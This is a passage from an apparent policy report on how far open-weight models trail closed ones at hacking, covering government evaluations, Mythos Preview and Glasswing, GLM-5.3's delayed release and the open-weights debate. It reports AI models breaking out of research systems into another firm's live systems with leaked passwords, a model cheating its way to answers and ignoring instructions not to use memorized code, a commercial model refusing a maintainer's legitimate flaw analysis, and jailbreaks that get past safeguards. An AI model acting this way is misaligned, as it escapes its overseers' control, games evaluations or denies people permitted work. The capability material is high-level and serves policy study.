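In Epoch's latest estimate, from October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking version of the index. This was between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and below Claude Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had since reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Their estimate also measures the lag at the time of the estimate, which had been growing since GLM-5.3 came out, so it can't be compared directly with Raschka's release-day figures.

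### The UK study of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more detailed study of models' hacking ability in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with earlier closed models on two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. A technical person who knew little about security could complete 18 of them, and 8 required more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task.

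The second was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which the model must plan and carry out in order without help. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model usually made ten runs.

| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, about 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
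| Network attack | Level with Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Cost per narrow task | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |
| Cost of a full-length attack run | $46, against about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $1.19, against about $85 |

(The costs per narrow task cover only tasks that both models solved every time.)

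AISI concluded that the lag was 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The models' own safeguards barely hindered the testing.

AISI gave several reasons for caution. It had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it had not customised its setup for them. Its cost figures used the developers' advertised prices, but it had run the open models through other providers. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also said it could not predict from the study whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

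AISI's follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, a closed model released in June, on three new and better-protected simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest one. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights in November, about five months after Mythos 5 came out, and AISI judged that the gap had broadly held. Even so, anyone could now download a much stronger hacking model than in July.

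### Why the long attack gave a longer lag

A long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 98% of the time and another 95%. They would look almost equal on separate tasks, but the first would finish all 32 steps in 52% of its runs and the second in 19%. Real steps also differ in difficulty, and a step that a model cannot complete blocks every step after it. AISI could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked a particular hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

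The timing of closed releases also exaggerates the lag, because a slightly weaker performance can add months to it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, so AISI matched it with the previous model, Opus 4.5, which was released more than two months earlier.

AISI considered the narrow tasks stronger evidence because it had many of them and only a few simulated networks. But a criminal who wants to break into a company has to complete a whole attack. If the longer lag on the simulated networks is real, defenders have somewhat more time than the narrow tasks suggest before open models can complete an attack unaided. A skilled attacker who needs help with only one step can get that help from an open model sooner.

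### What biases the figures

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models vary with the method. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched scores on a popular index and put it 2.2 months behind. AISI's narrow tasks put it five months behind, and the network attack put it more than seven months behind. CAISI tested five subjects and put it about eight months behind.

One likely reason is that developers tune their models to public tests, which raises scores more than real ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on those with secret questions. Epoch AI cites the same pattern as a reason its own estimate may be too low. Secret tests are often also newer and harder, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

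CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are mixed on this point. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public programming test, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5, but only 42% on CAISI's own private test, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. But the gap between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8, measured in odds, was about the same on both tests.

Weaker elicitation can have the opposite effect, making a model look less capable than it is. Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best, through instructions, software tools or extra attempts. Testers who use one standard setup may miss what a particular model needs. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a form of instructions that Z.ai recommends. Attackers who fine-tune a downloaded model for a specific task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, may get better performance from it than testers measured on release day.

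Unreleased closed models make the true lag longer than it looks. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company uses a model internally for three months before announcing it, its real lead is three months longer. But defenders can't use a model to prepare until they have access to it, and a restricted release such as Mythos Preview gives some defenders access before others.

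Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking from AISI, CAISI and Epoch all fall between four and seven months, although the three used different tests and models. That is the best-supported range for 2026. The lag in general ability is less certain, because more of the evidence comes from public benchmarks.

### How much hardware holds people back

Running Kimi K3 takes nearly twenty data-centre chips. The model is almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Renting those chips would cost about $40 an hour at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed in its cost estimate for V3.

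A criminal group with a modest budget could afford that, and using a hosted copy can cost even less, as AISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reported that each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42 in AISI's December tests. But a hosting company may notice what a customer is doing, and a company that rents out chips at least knows who is paying. Someone who wants to avoid leaving that trail has to own the machines or use a smaller model.

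Smaller models catch up slightly later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics chips matched the frontier's performance within a year or less. A more recent Qwen model, released in February 2026 with 35 billion weights, fits this pattern. Epoch scored a hosted version at 144.9, between OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 (142.8) and its o3 from April 2025 (147.3). If compressed as tightly as OpenAI's open-weight models, the Qwen model would take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming card.

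This leaves two periods in which to prepare for a closed model's new ability. After several months, anyone who can pay for hosting or rented chips can get the ability from an open model. After roughly a year, people may be able to run a model with that ability on a good home computer, where no company can see what they do. The one-year estimate comes from general benchmarks, though, and small models might take longer to manage a task as long as AISI's network attack.

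### Why a short lag supports both sides

Supporters of openness can argue that a lag of a few months means withholding weights hardly justifies the harm it does. Researchers lose access to the weights, some defenders have to use closed models that refuse their requests, and attackers still get a comparable model within a year. A short lag also tends to lower the marginal risk of any one open release.

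Supporters of restriction can reply that time becomes more valuable when there is less of it. Suppose, with invented figures, that defenders fix half of the remaining serious flaws each month, starting with the worst:

| Length of window | Flaws left when it closes | Extra flaws left if it is one month shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5 months | 3% | 3% |
| 2 months | 25% | 25% |

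Losing a month leaves many more people exposed when the window is short than when it is long. AI may also progress more in a month than it used to. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on Epoch's general index, above what the earlier trend predicted. If the frontier moves faster and the lag stays the same, the difference in ability between open and closed models grows, and defenders face a larger jump each time an open model catches up.

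The argument that an ability will soon be public anyway also assumes that somebody will publish it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, from Moonshot, was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure, and the best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. If the Chinese labs had kept their weights private, the lag might have been almost twice as long. Closed developers also have some influence over the lag, since distillation through their services may help rivals catch up. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

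The two arguments apply differently to different defences. A browser maker that can fix a flaw and update its users within weeks gains a lot from a four-to-seven-month window, but a hospital that replaces its equipment once a decade gains much less, unless somebody else protects its network in the meantime. None of these studies measured the lag in dangerous biology, where defenders may need years to develop a vaccine or stockpile equipment. AISI warned against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

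## April to October 2026: one hacking-capable model withheld, others released

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and let only selected defenders use it. This began the closest thing yet to a test of withholding a model. Between June and August, Chinese labs published the weights of three models, each more capable at hacking than the last. The third, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was about as good as Mythos Preview at turning known software flaws into working attacks.

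### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do what an attacker wants. Anthropic expected other developers' models to gain the same ability, so it offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations used it to look for flaws in critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put the programme's size at more than $100 million.

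Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models private but usually sells access to the models. Ordinary customers could not buy access to Mythos Preview, so this period is a test of a stricter policy than keeping the weights closed.

At first the public had few numbers to judge the decision by. Anthropic later explained that the public exploit benchmarks were too easy for the model, so its staff had asked it to find unknown flaws and build exploits for them. Two harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, appeared soon afterwards. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported further progress on hacking puzzles and a significant improvement in long simulated attacks.

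Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. According to Epoch AI, some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. Figures that CAISI published in July partly support them. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview 65.6%, but Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview was therefore better at building exploits, the ability Anthropic had cited, but not at hacking in general. Calling a product too dangerous to sell also brings publicity, as critics said of GPT-2, though Anthropic gave up some sales by withholding the model.

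### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI tested the model with ExploitBench, which Carnegie Mellon University researchers built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the flaw, then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. A grading program runs the exploit and awards up to 16 points for what it achieves. The highest result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code.

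GLM-5.2 earned 21.4% of the available points, well under half of Mythos Preview's 57.2%. It also trailed GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (38.1%), which anyone could pay to use. CAISI had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities, so the public versions would have helped a criminal less.

GLM-5.2's safeguards responded mainly to how a request was worded. CAISI sent it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But when CAISI asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose, in ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns each, it never refused. A model that refused such work would also refuse defenders, who build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. CAISI added that people who run the weights themselves can remove the refusals, so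 an attacker could get at least as much help from the model as CAISI did.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) on 23 July, before anyone could download the model. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws tested, while the leading models achieved it on an average of 20.

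The institutes also used the 32-step simulated network attack from AISI's study of the capability lag. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

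Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, according to Forkast (2026). Government testers already had the kind of findings that many people say they should have before a release, but there is no sign that the findings changed this one. Moonshot may have found the results reassuring, since closed models were far ahead.

### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had warned the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the company would therefore delay releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments, and API customers got access before the weights came out.

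Z.ai wrote that the hacking ability had developed faster than it expected, although the company had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise on hacking tasks. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and got all the improvement from later training. Even if Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3, a well-equipped group could in principle have tried similar training on GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public since June.

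Reports disagree about when the weights appeared. KIberblick gives 28 August, the end of the promised two weeks. *GLM-5.3*, a post by the Italian IT company noze, gives 25 August. The identifier in the model's Hugging Face record, *GLM-5.3* (2026), also contains a creation time on that day. Z.ai may have set up the page on the 25th and made it public on the 28th.

They also describe the model differently. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a model with 320 billion weights under the MIT licence. Those details fit GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released the same week. The full GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, and its Hugging Face record lists the licence as "other".

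The GLM-5.3 licence closely follows the MIT text but adds one condition for companies that sell access to models and have, with their affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months. They must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially, and Z.ai decides what the review covers. Z.ai could use the review to make the largest cloud companies monitor their customers, or to hold back hosts that compete with its own service. The condition doesn't restrict smaller hosts or anyone who runs the model privately.

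Hardware limits private use more than the licence does. KIberblick lists compressed versions from 217 to 801 gigabytes, and the smallest is noticeably lower in quality. A 467-gigabyte version would just fit on a desktop computer that costs a little over €10,000. KIberblick still considers the model practical mainly for hosting companies and firms with their own clusters. By 2 September people had downloaded the main version 94,403 times.

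### What two weeks could change

Z.ai had two weeks to train the model to refuse more requests, but later tests found little protection in the published weights. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the official version refused none of the 13 simulated attacks the security company Irregular asked it to carry out. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

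Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and like CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, Anthropic's comparison was between a model without filters and one with its host's filters. Fine-tuning could remove any refusals added during the two-week delay, and a longer delay would not have changed that.

A delay can still help if people fix flaws in the meantime. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. According to noze's post *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's public ledger on 18 August listed 53 of them as disclosed. The other 2,383 were under embargo, so Z.ai was withholding the details. An embargo normally gives maintainers time to write a fix before the details are published.

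Unless maintainers dealt with most of those flaws in the next ten days, Z.ai published the model while much of the software was still vulnerable. Z.ai's list of flaws was under embargo, but anyone who downloaded the model could run it on the same code and might find the same flaws. Two weeks is also about half the time that security researchers often allow for a single flaw, according to Gokaslan in 2019.

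Z.ai delayed the release until a chosen date. Tying it to repairs, for example by waiting until maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws, would have protected people better. KIberblick wrote that outsiders could not judge what the delay had achieved, but found it remarkable that a lab known for quick releases had waited at all. The delay also gave Z.ai a chance to cancel the release if its partners found something worse than expected.

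### What outside testers found in GLM-5.3

Several groups ran ExploitBench on these models, each with its own setup, so the results are comparable within a row of this table but not between rows.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | 21.4% | Not tested | Not tested | Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% |
| UK and US institutes, July | 24.4% | 32.2% | Not tested | Leading US models 76.2% on average |
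| Z.ai, August | 24.4% | Not listed | 54.4% | Not listed |
| CAISI, September | Not listed | Not listed | About 61% | Not listed |
| Japan's institute, October | 21.0% | Not tested | 52.1% | Opus 4.8 32.6% |

CAISI's September figure counts the best of three tries at each flaw, while Japan's institute allowed one. The difference can be large, since a model that succeeds on 30% of single tries would succeed at least once in three tries on 66% of tasks if the tries were independent. Fasano and colleagues reported that CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

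Japan's AI Safety Institute almost reached a very different conclusion. On 2 October, five weeks after GLM-5.3 became public, it reported from tests of GLM-5.2 that the ability to build advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points out of 16 in the institute's first test of it, below GLM-5.2's 2.80, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

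The institute found from the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the grading program in 32 of the 41 tasks, so it could not have scored on them whatever it had built. After the staff changed three settings that control how the testing software handles a model's reasoning, GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. The institute did not determine which setting mattered most.

A tester who stopped after the first run would have thought GLM-5.3 almost harmless, a serious mistake before an open release. The institute warned that failure under one setup does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because people who download the model can keep changing the tools and instructions.

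In the second run, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the top level, on seven of the 41 flaws. One attempt at all 41 cost an estimated $679, or about $97 for each of those seven. GLM-5.2 reached the top level on none and Opus 4.8 on one. GLM-5.3's lead over Opus 4.8 is less certain because the institute reused Opus 4.8's score from the earlier round instead of retesting it with the new settings.

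These exploits worked against V8 alone. A real browser isolates V8 from the rest of the computer, so an attacker would need to break through further protections. The flaws were also already public, and GLM-5.3 may have seen fixes or exploits for them in training. ExploitBench therefore shows that the model can build attacks on software people have not updated, which is a serious danger, but not that it can find new flaws.

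Irregular tested whole attacks instead. Its 13 scenarios drew on real incidents and required the model to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The first closed model to show this kind of progress in Irregular's tests was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3's weights. As in AISI's study, open models seem to trail closed ones by more in long attacks than in separate tasks.

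Irregular also planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, code the model had memorized in training contributed to the result. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. A model that has memorized the original program may find a planted flaw by detecting what the testers changed. This doesn't help it find undiscovered flaws in real use, because those are already in the original. Closed models also relied on memory, so this kind of test may overstate what all of these models can find.

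### How long the head start lasted

The length of Anthropic's head start depends on when an open-weight model became a fair match for Mythos Preview.

| Event in 2026 | Days after 7 April | Exploit-building ability |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2's weights published, 16 June | 70 | Well under half of Mythos Preview's score in CAISI's test |
| Kimi K3's weights published, 27 July | 111 | No arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks |
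| GLM-5.3 announced, 14 August | 129 | Close to Mythos Preview, but no public weights |
| GLM-5.3's weights published, 28 August | 143 | Close to Mythos Preview |

GLM-5.3 is the best candidate for an open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview at hacking. In a comparison cited in *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026), it built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a gap that chance could easily produce. Mythos Preview's head start was therefore 143 days, or a little under five months, and 140 days if people could download the weights from the 25th. That falls within the four to seven months that AISI estimated for hacking ability.

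Defenders may have had less than 143 days in practice, because an organisation that joined Glasswing in June got less than three months. But attackers also needed time to download GLM-5.3, set it up and learn to use it. Defenders with Mythos Preview had the 143-day lead only over people using open weights. GPT-5.5 had some of the same ability and was on sale for much of that time, although its safeguards and monitoring made misuse harder.

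GLM-5.3 had caught up with Anthropic's April model but not with the frontier in August. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, which Epoch AI described as a modest improvement on hacking benchmarks. Z.ai's own results also suggest that GLM-5.3 was better at finding flaws than exploiting them, which the company acknowledged, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. On CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, it scored 84.5%, slightly ahead of the closed models Claude Fable 5 (83.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (83.6%). On ExploitGym, it completed 130 of 869 exploit-building tasks within the longer time limit, against 247 for Fable 5 and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol. noze points out that Z.ai did not itself run the closed models on ExploitGym, so those gaps are approximate.

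### What the head start bought

Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws, but finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix. The total doesn't show how many flaws were still unpatched when GLM-5.3's weights came out.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly maintainers fix the flaws. Suppose the partners had found exactly 10,000 at the start. If maintainers fixed half of the remaining flaws each month, the rate assumed in the earlier comparison of preparation windows, about 300 would still be open after five months. If they fixed a tenth each month, about 5,900 would remain. The danger would fall faster than the number of open flaws if maintainers fixed the worst ones first.

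A model that finds flaws quickly does not necessarily speed up repairs, because people still have to check that each report is real, judge how serious it is, write a fix that doesn't break anything and persuade users to install it. noze cites CyberGym research in which automated testing produced 759 crashes, and people who examined them confirmed nine previously unknown flaws. A maintainer who receives that many reports may spend more time rejecting false alarms than fixing flaws.

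Withholding Mythos Preview gave people more time to fix flaws, but the value of that time depended on how many people could check reports and write fixes. Developers that restrict a model's release therefore have a reason to help pay for repairs. Without repairs, a long list of reported flaws could itself become dangerous, because more people know about each flaw once it is reported.

### The case for giving defenders open models

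Glasswing was open only to invited defenders, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, or a hospital with two IT staff, had little chance of an invitation. GLM-5.3 was available to all of them by September, and it was cheap. In the Japanese tests, GLM-5.3 needed more computing than Opus 4.8 to earn its first points on a flaw, but its estimated cost was $3.70, compared with $7.26 for Opus 4.8. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws.

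eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that an organisation running the model itself has to provide its own access controls, monitoring and testing. A small one may not manage that. But it avoids refusals like the ones Hugging Face met in July. KIberblick describes an open-source maintainer whose commercial model refused to analyse a flaw in the maintainer's own program.

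The flaws GLM-5.3 found are impressive evidence of what it can do for defenders. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that they affected operating systems, browser engines and network protocols, and that some were about 40 years old. It rates 1,097 of them as medium to high severity, while noze calls the same number critical or high. All these figures come from Z.ai, which was promoting the model.

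But Z.ai had reported those flaws before it published the weights. It could have found them and run OpenVuln with a closed model, so the flaws do not show that defenders needed downloadable weights. The extra benefit of open weights is what other defenders have done with them since 28 August, and nobody has published a count of that. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is still a better example of how open weights help defenders.

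GLM-5.3 may favour defenders somewhat, because it is better at finding flaws than exploiting them. A defender can repair a flaw after finding it, while an attacker still has to exploit it. This advantage disappears when the flaw is already public and the victim has not installed the fix, because the attacker can skip the search. Japan's institute proposed testing which known flaws an open model can exploit and using the results to decide which fixes to install first. It has not yet tested whether this works better than existing methods.

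KIberblick doubts that the release helps attackers as much as the headlines suggest, since anyone who can afford the hardware could also have paid $20 for a closed model. That comparison leaves out the filters and account bans that come with the subscription. Attackers also may not need to buy hardware. 日本時事新聞 mentions a report of attackers installing an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over.

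### What nobody can observe

By 6 October, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that this weakened the case for banning them. The lack of an attributed attack is fair evidence against the prediction of an immediate disaster. But the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and a break-in can go unnoticed for longer than that. Investigators also rarely learn which model an attacker ran on private machines.

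Measuring what withholding achieved would require comparing these months with what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April or published its weights. More attackers would have had the model, but so would more defenders, including many whom Glasswing left out. Prevented attacks can't be counted because they leave no record. There is also no comparison group, since nearly all companies use some of the same software, and Glasswing's repairs protect outsiders as well as partners.

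Other changes during the same months make the comparison even harder. Defenders and attackers could both use GPT-5.5, and new closed models kept appearing. Anthropic's announcement may have encouraged other labs to train their models for hacking, or made companies install updates faster. Any of these changes could partly explain the lack of a visible rise in attacks in September, just as any could have partly explained a rise.

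Researchers could still narrow the range of plausible answers by testing how many of the old flaws GLM-5.3 can find and exploit in programs as they were before Glasswing's partners fixed them. If it can exploit very few, the head start probably removed few flaws that attackers could have exploited with the new model. If it can exploit hundreds, the repairs prevented at least the possibility of serious harm, though nobody would know how many attackers would have tried. To keep the model from relying on memory, the researchers would need flaws whose fixes became public after its training ended. They would also need the date of each repair, and Anthropic and its partners probably have the most complete records.

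## 2025 and 2026: companies and governments dispute the rules

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 brought the dispute over open weights to Washington. In 2025 the Trump administration's Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have stopped Americans from using their technology without a licence. After the launch, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), officials were weighing purchasing limits, security warnings and regulatory pressure, which would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them.

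### The letter of 24 July

American companies answered with Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Twenty-five companies signed it at first, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. They argued that open weights let businesses and universities build on advanced models cheaply, strengthen competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argued that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers use advanced AI, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

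The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban and wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits harms that build up gradually, such as fraud, but works poorly for a rare catastrophe, because the weights would already be public when the harm occurred. The signatories did not say whether a dangerous result in a laboratory test would count as demonstrated harm.

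Most of the signatories stood to gain from open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and many of the smaller signatories build products on models they didn't have to train. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) noted that all the model developers among the first 25 signatories already published weights.

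Makers of leading closed models signed too, including Google, SpaceX (which now owns xAI) and, a little later, OpenAI. They gave up little by signing, since the letter did not commit anyone to publish a model. They also had their own reason to oppose government limits. On 12 June the Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreigner access to two new closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought that this episode made the signatories' worry about new restrictions reasonable.

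### Amodei's reply

Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called the company the most prominent holdout and described accusations that it wanted to shield its closed models from competition. On 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on the company's website that it had never advocated banning open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

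Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for war or repression. He argued that this danger did not depend on whether the weights were published, and that the worst such model might be one trained in secret for an army. His second fear was that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models would pursue harmful goals of their own. He thought open weights were potentially riskier than closed ones in this respect, but that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing these crimes.

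He instead proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. He accepted much of the letter's economic case but rejected its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology it would help attackers more, because an attacker with a capable enough model might quickly make a pandemic virus, while defenders would need years to respond.

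All three measures would also help Anthropic commercially. Fewer chips and less distillation would hold back its cheapest rivals, and a mandatory test would probably be harder for an open-weight model to pass, because its developer cannot rely on filters or on blocking accounts. Amodei's argument against a ban is still sound, and he made it even though a ban would have protected his company from competition.

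His position would still amount to a ban on the most dangerous models, because a mandatory test protects people only if developers may not publish models that fail it. Testers would have to show the danger in each case, which an outright ban would not require. By late 2026 the danger was no longer hypothetical, since open-weight models could already carry out parts of a serious cyberattack.

### Brockman's warning

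In mid-August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *The Defender’s Window*, a post aimed mainly at companies' security teams. He wrote that earlier in the year OpenAI had begun releasing its models' hacking abilities only to trusted defenders, and that other developers had since published open-weight models only a few months behind. He expected the next open-weight model, due at the end of August, to make the threat considerably worse. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* identified that model as GLM-5.3, based on the link in his post.

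Brockman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated its own models. In the July incident at Hugging Face, the models broke out of OpenAI's research systems and into another company's live systems, partly by using passwords that had leaked online. Brockman did not make this argument, but his admission also supports caution about publishing weights, because no one can recall them if a developer has underestimated the model.

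He did not ask for restrictions on open weights, which is consistent with OpenAI's signature on the letter. He treated the releases as a fact and told companies to find and fix their flaws before attackers found them. As an example, he had a publicly available OpenAI model inspect his simple website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour.

The advice is sensible and also promotes OpenAI's products. Brockman recommended its coding agent and its access programme for security teams, though he added that competitors sold alternatives. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares at the time. According to The Next Web, it had also, at the end of July, disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, and had not said who would approve such assessments in future.

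### Those who fear loss of control

Some supporters of open weights suspected that people who worry about AI escaping human control were behind the push for a ban. The blogger Scott Alexander, who shares that worry, reported in his August essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral. He added that a few had proposed policies that would make open-weight models impossible, but only as a side effect.

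Alexander was neutral too. He argued that nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful AI reliably safe, so hobbyists with downloaded models are not undoing a solution that the big companies have found. If the companies did find one, he argued, open models would still be about six months behind, and the safe closed systems could use that time to warn people and prepare.

Alexander thought a takeover by a superintelligent AI would come without warning, so people have to prepare in advance. He expected hacking and bioterrorism to give warning, because AI would double an attacker's effectiveness before it multiplied it a thousandfold, and governments would react hard to the first deaths or the first enormous theft. He concluded that campaigners should save their political influence for dangers that give no warning. He also valued open weights because they let people own their AI rather than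 use it on a company's terms.

He raised the main counterargument himself. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that the danger might grow from slightly higher to enormously higher before anyone attempts an attack. A second problem is that a ban cannot remove weights already in circulation. It would stop the danger from growing but leave it at the level of the last model published, so waiting is safe only if that model is not yet capable of a catastrophe. Waiting is a reasonable risk for hacking, where the damage so far has been limited and defenders can repair flaws, but a much worse one for biology.

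### What European law requires

The three largest regulators treat open weights differently:

| | Rules that bear on open weights | What open models are spared | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The AI Act, which is binding | Some paperwork, unless the model poses a "systemic risk" | Safety and people's rights |
| United States | A voluntary testing framework and export controls | Reportedly, the whole testing framework | National security and competition with China |
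| China | Binding content rules for public services; draft export controls | Export limits on technology that is already public | Political content and control of exports |

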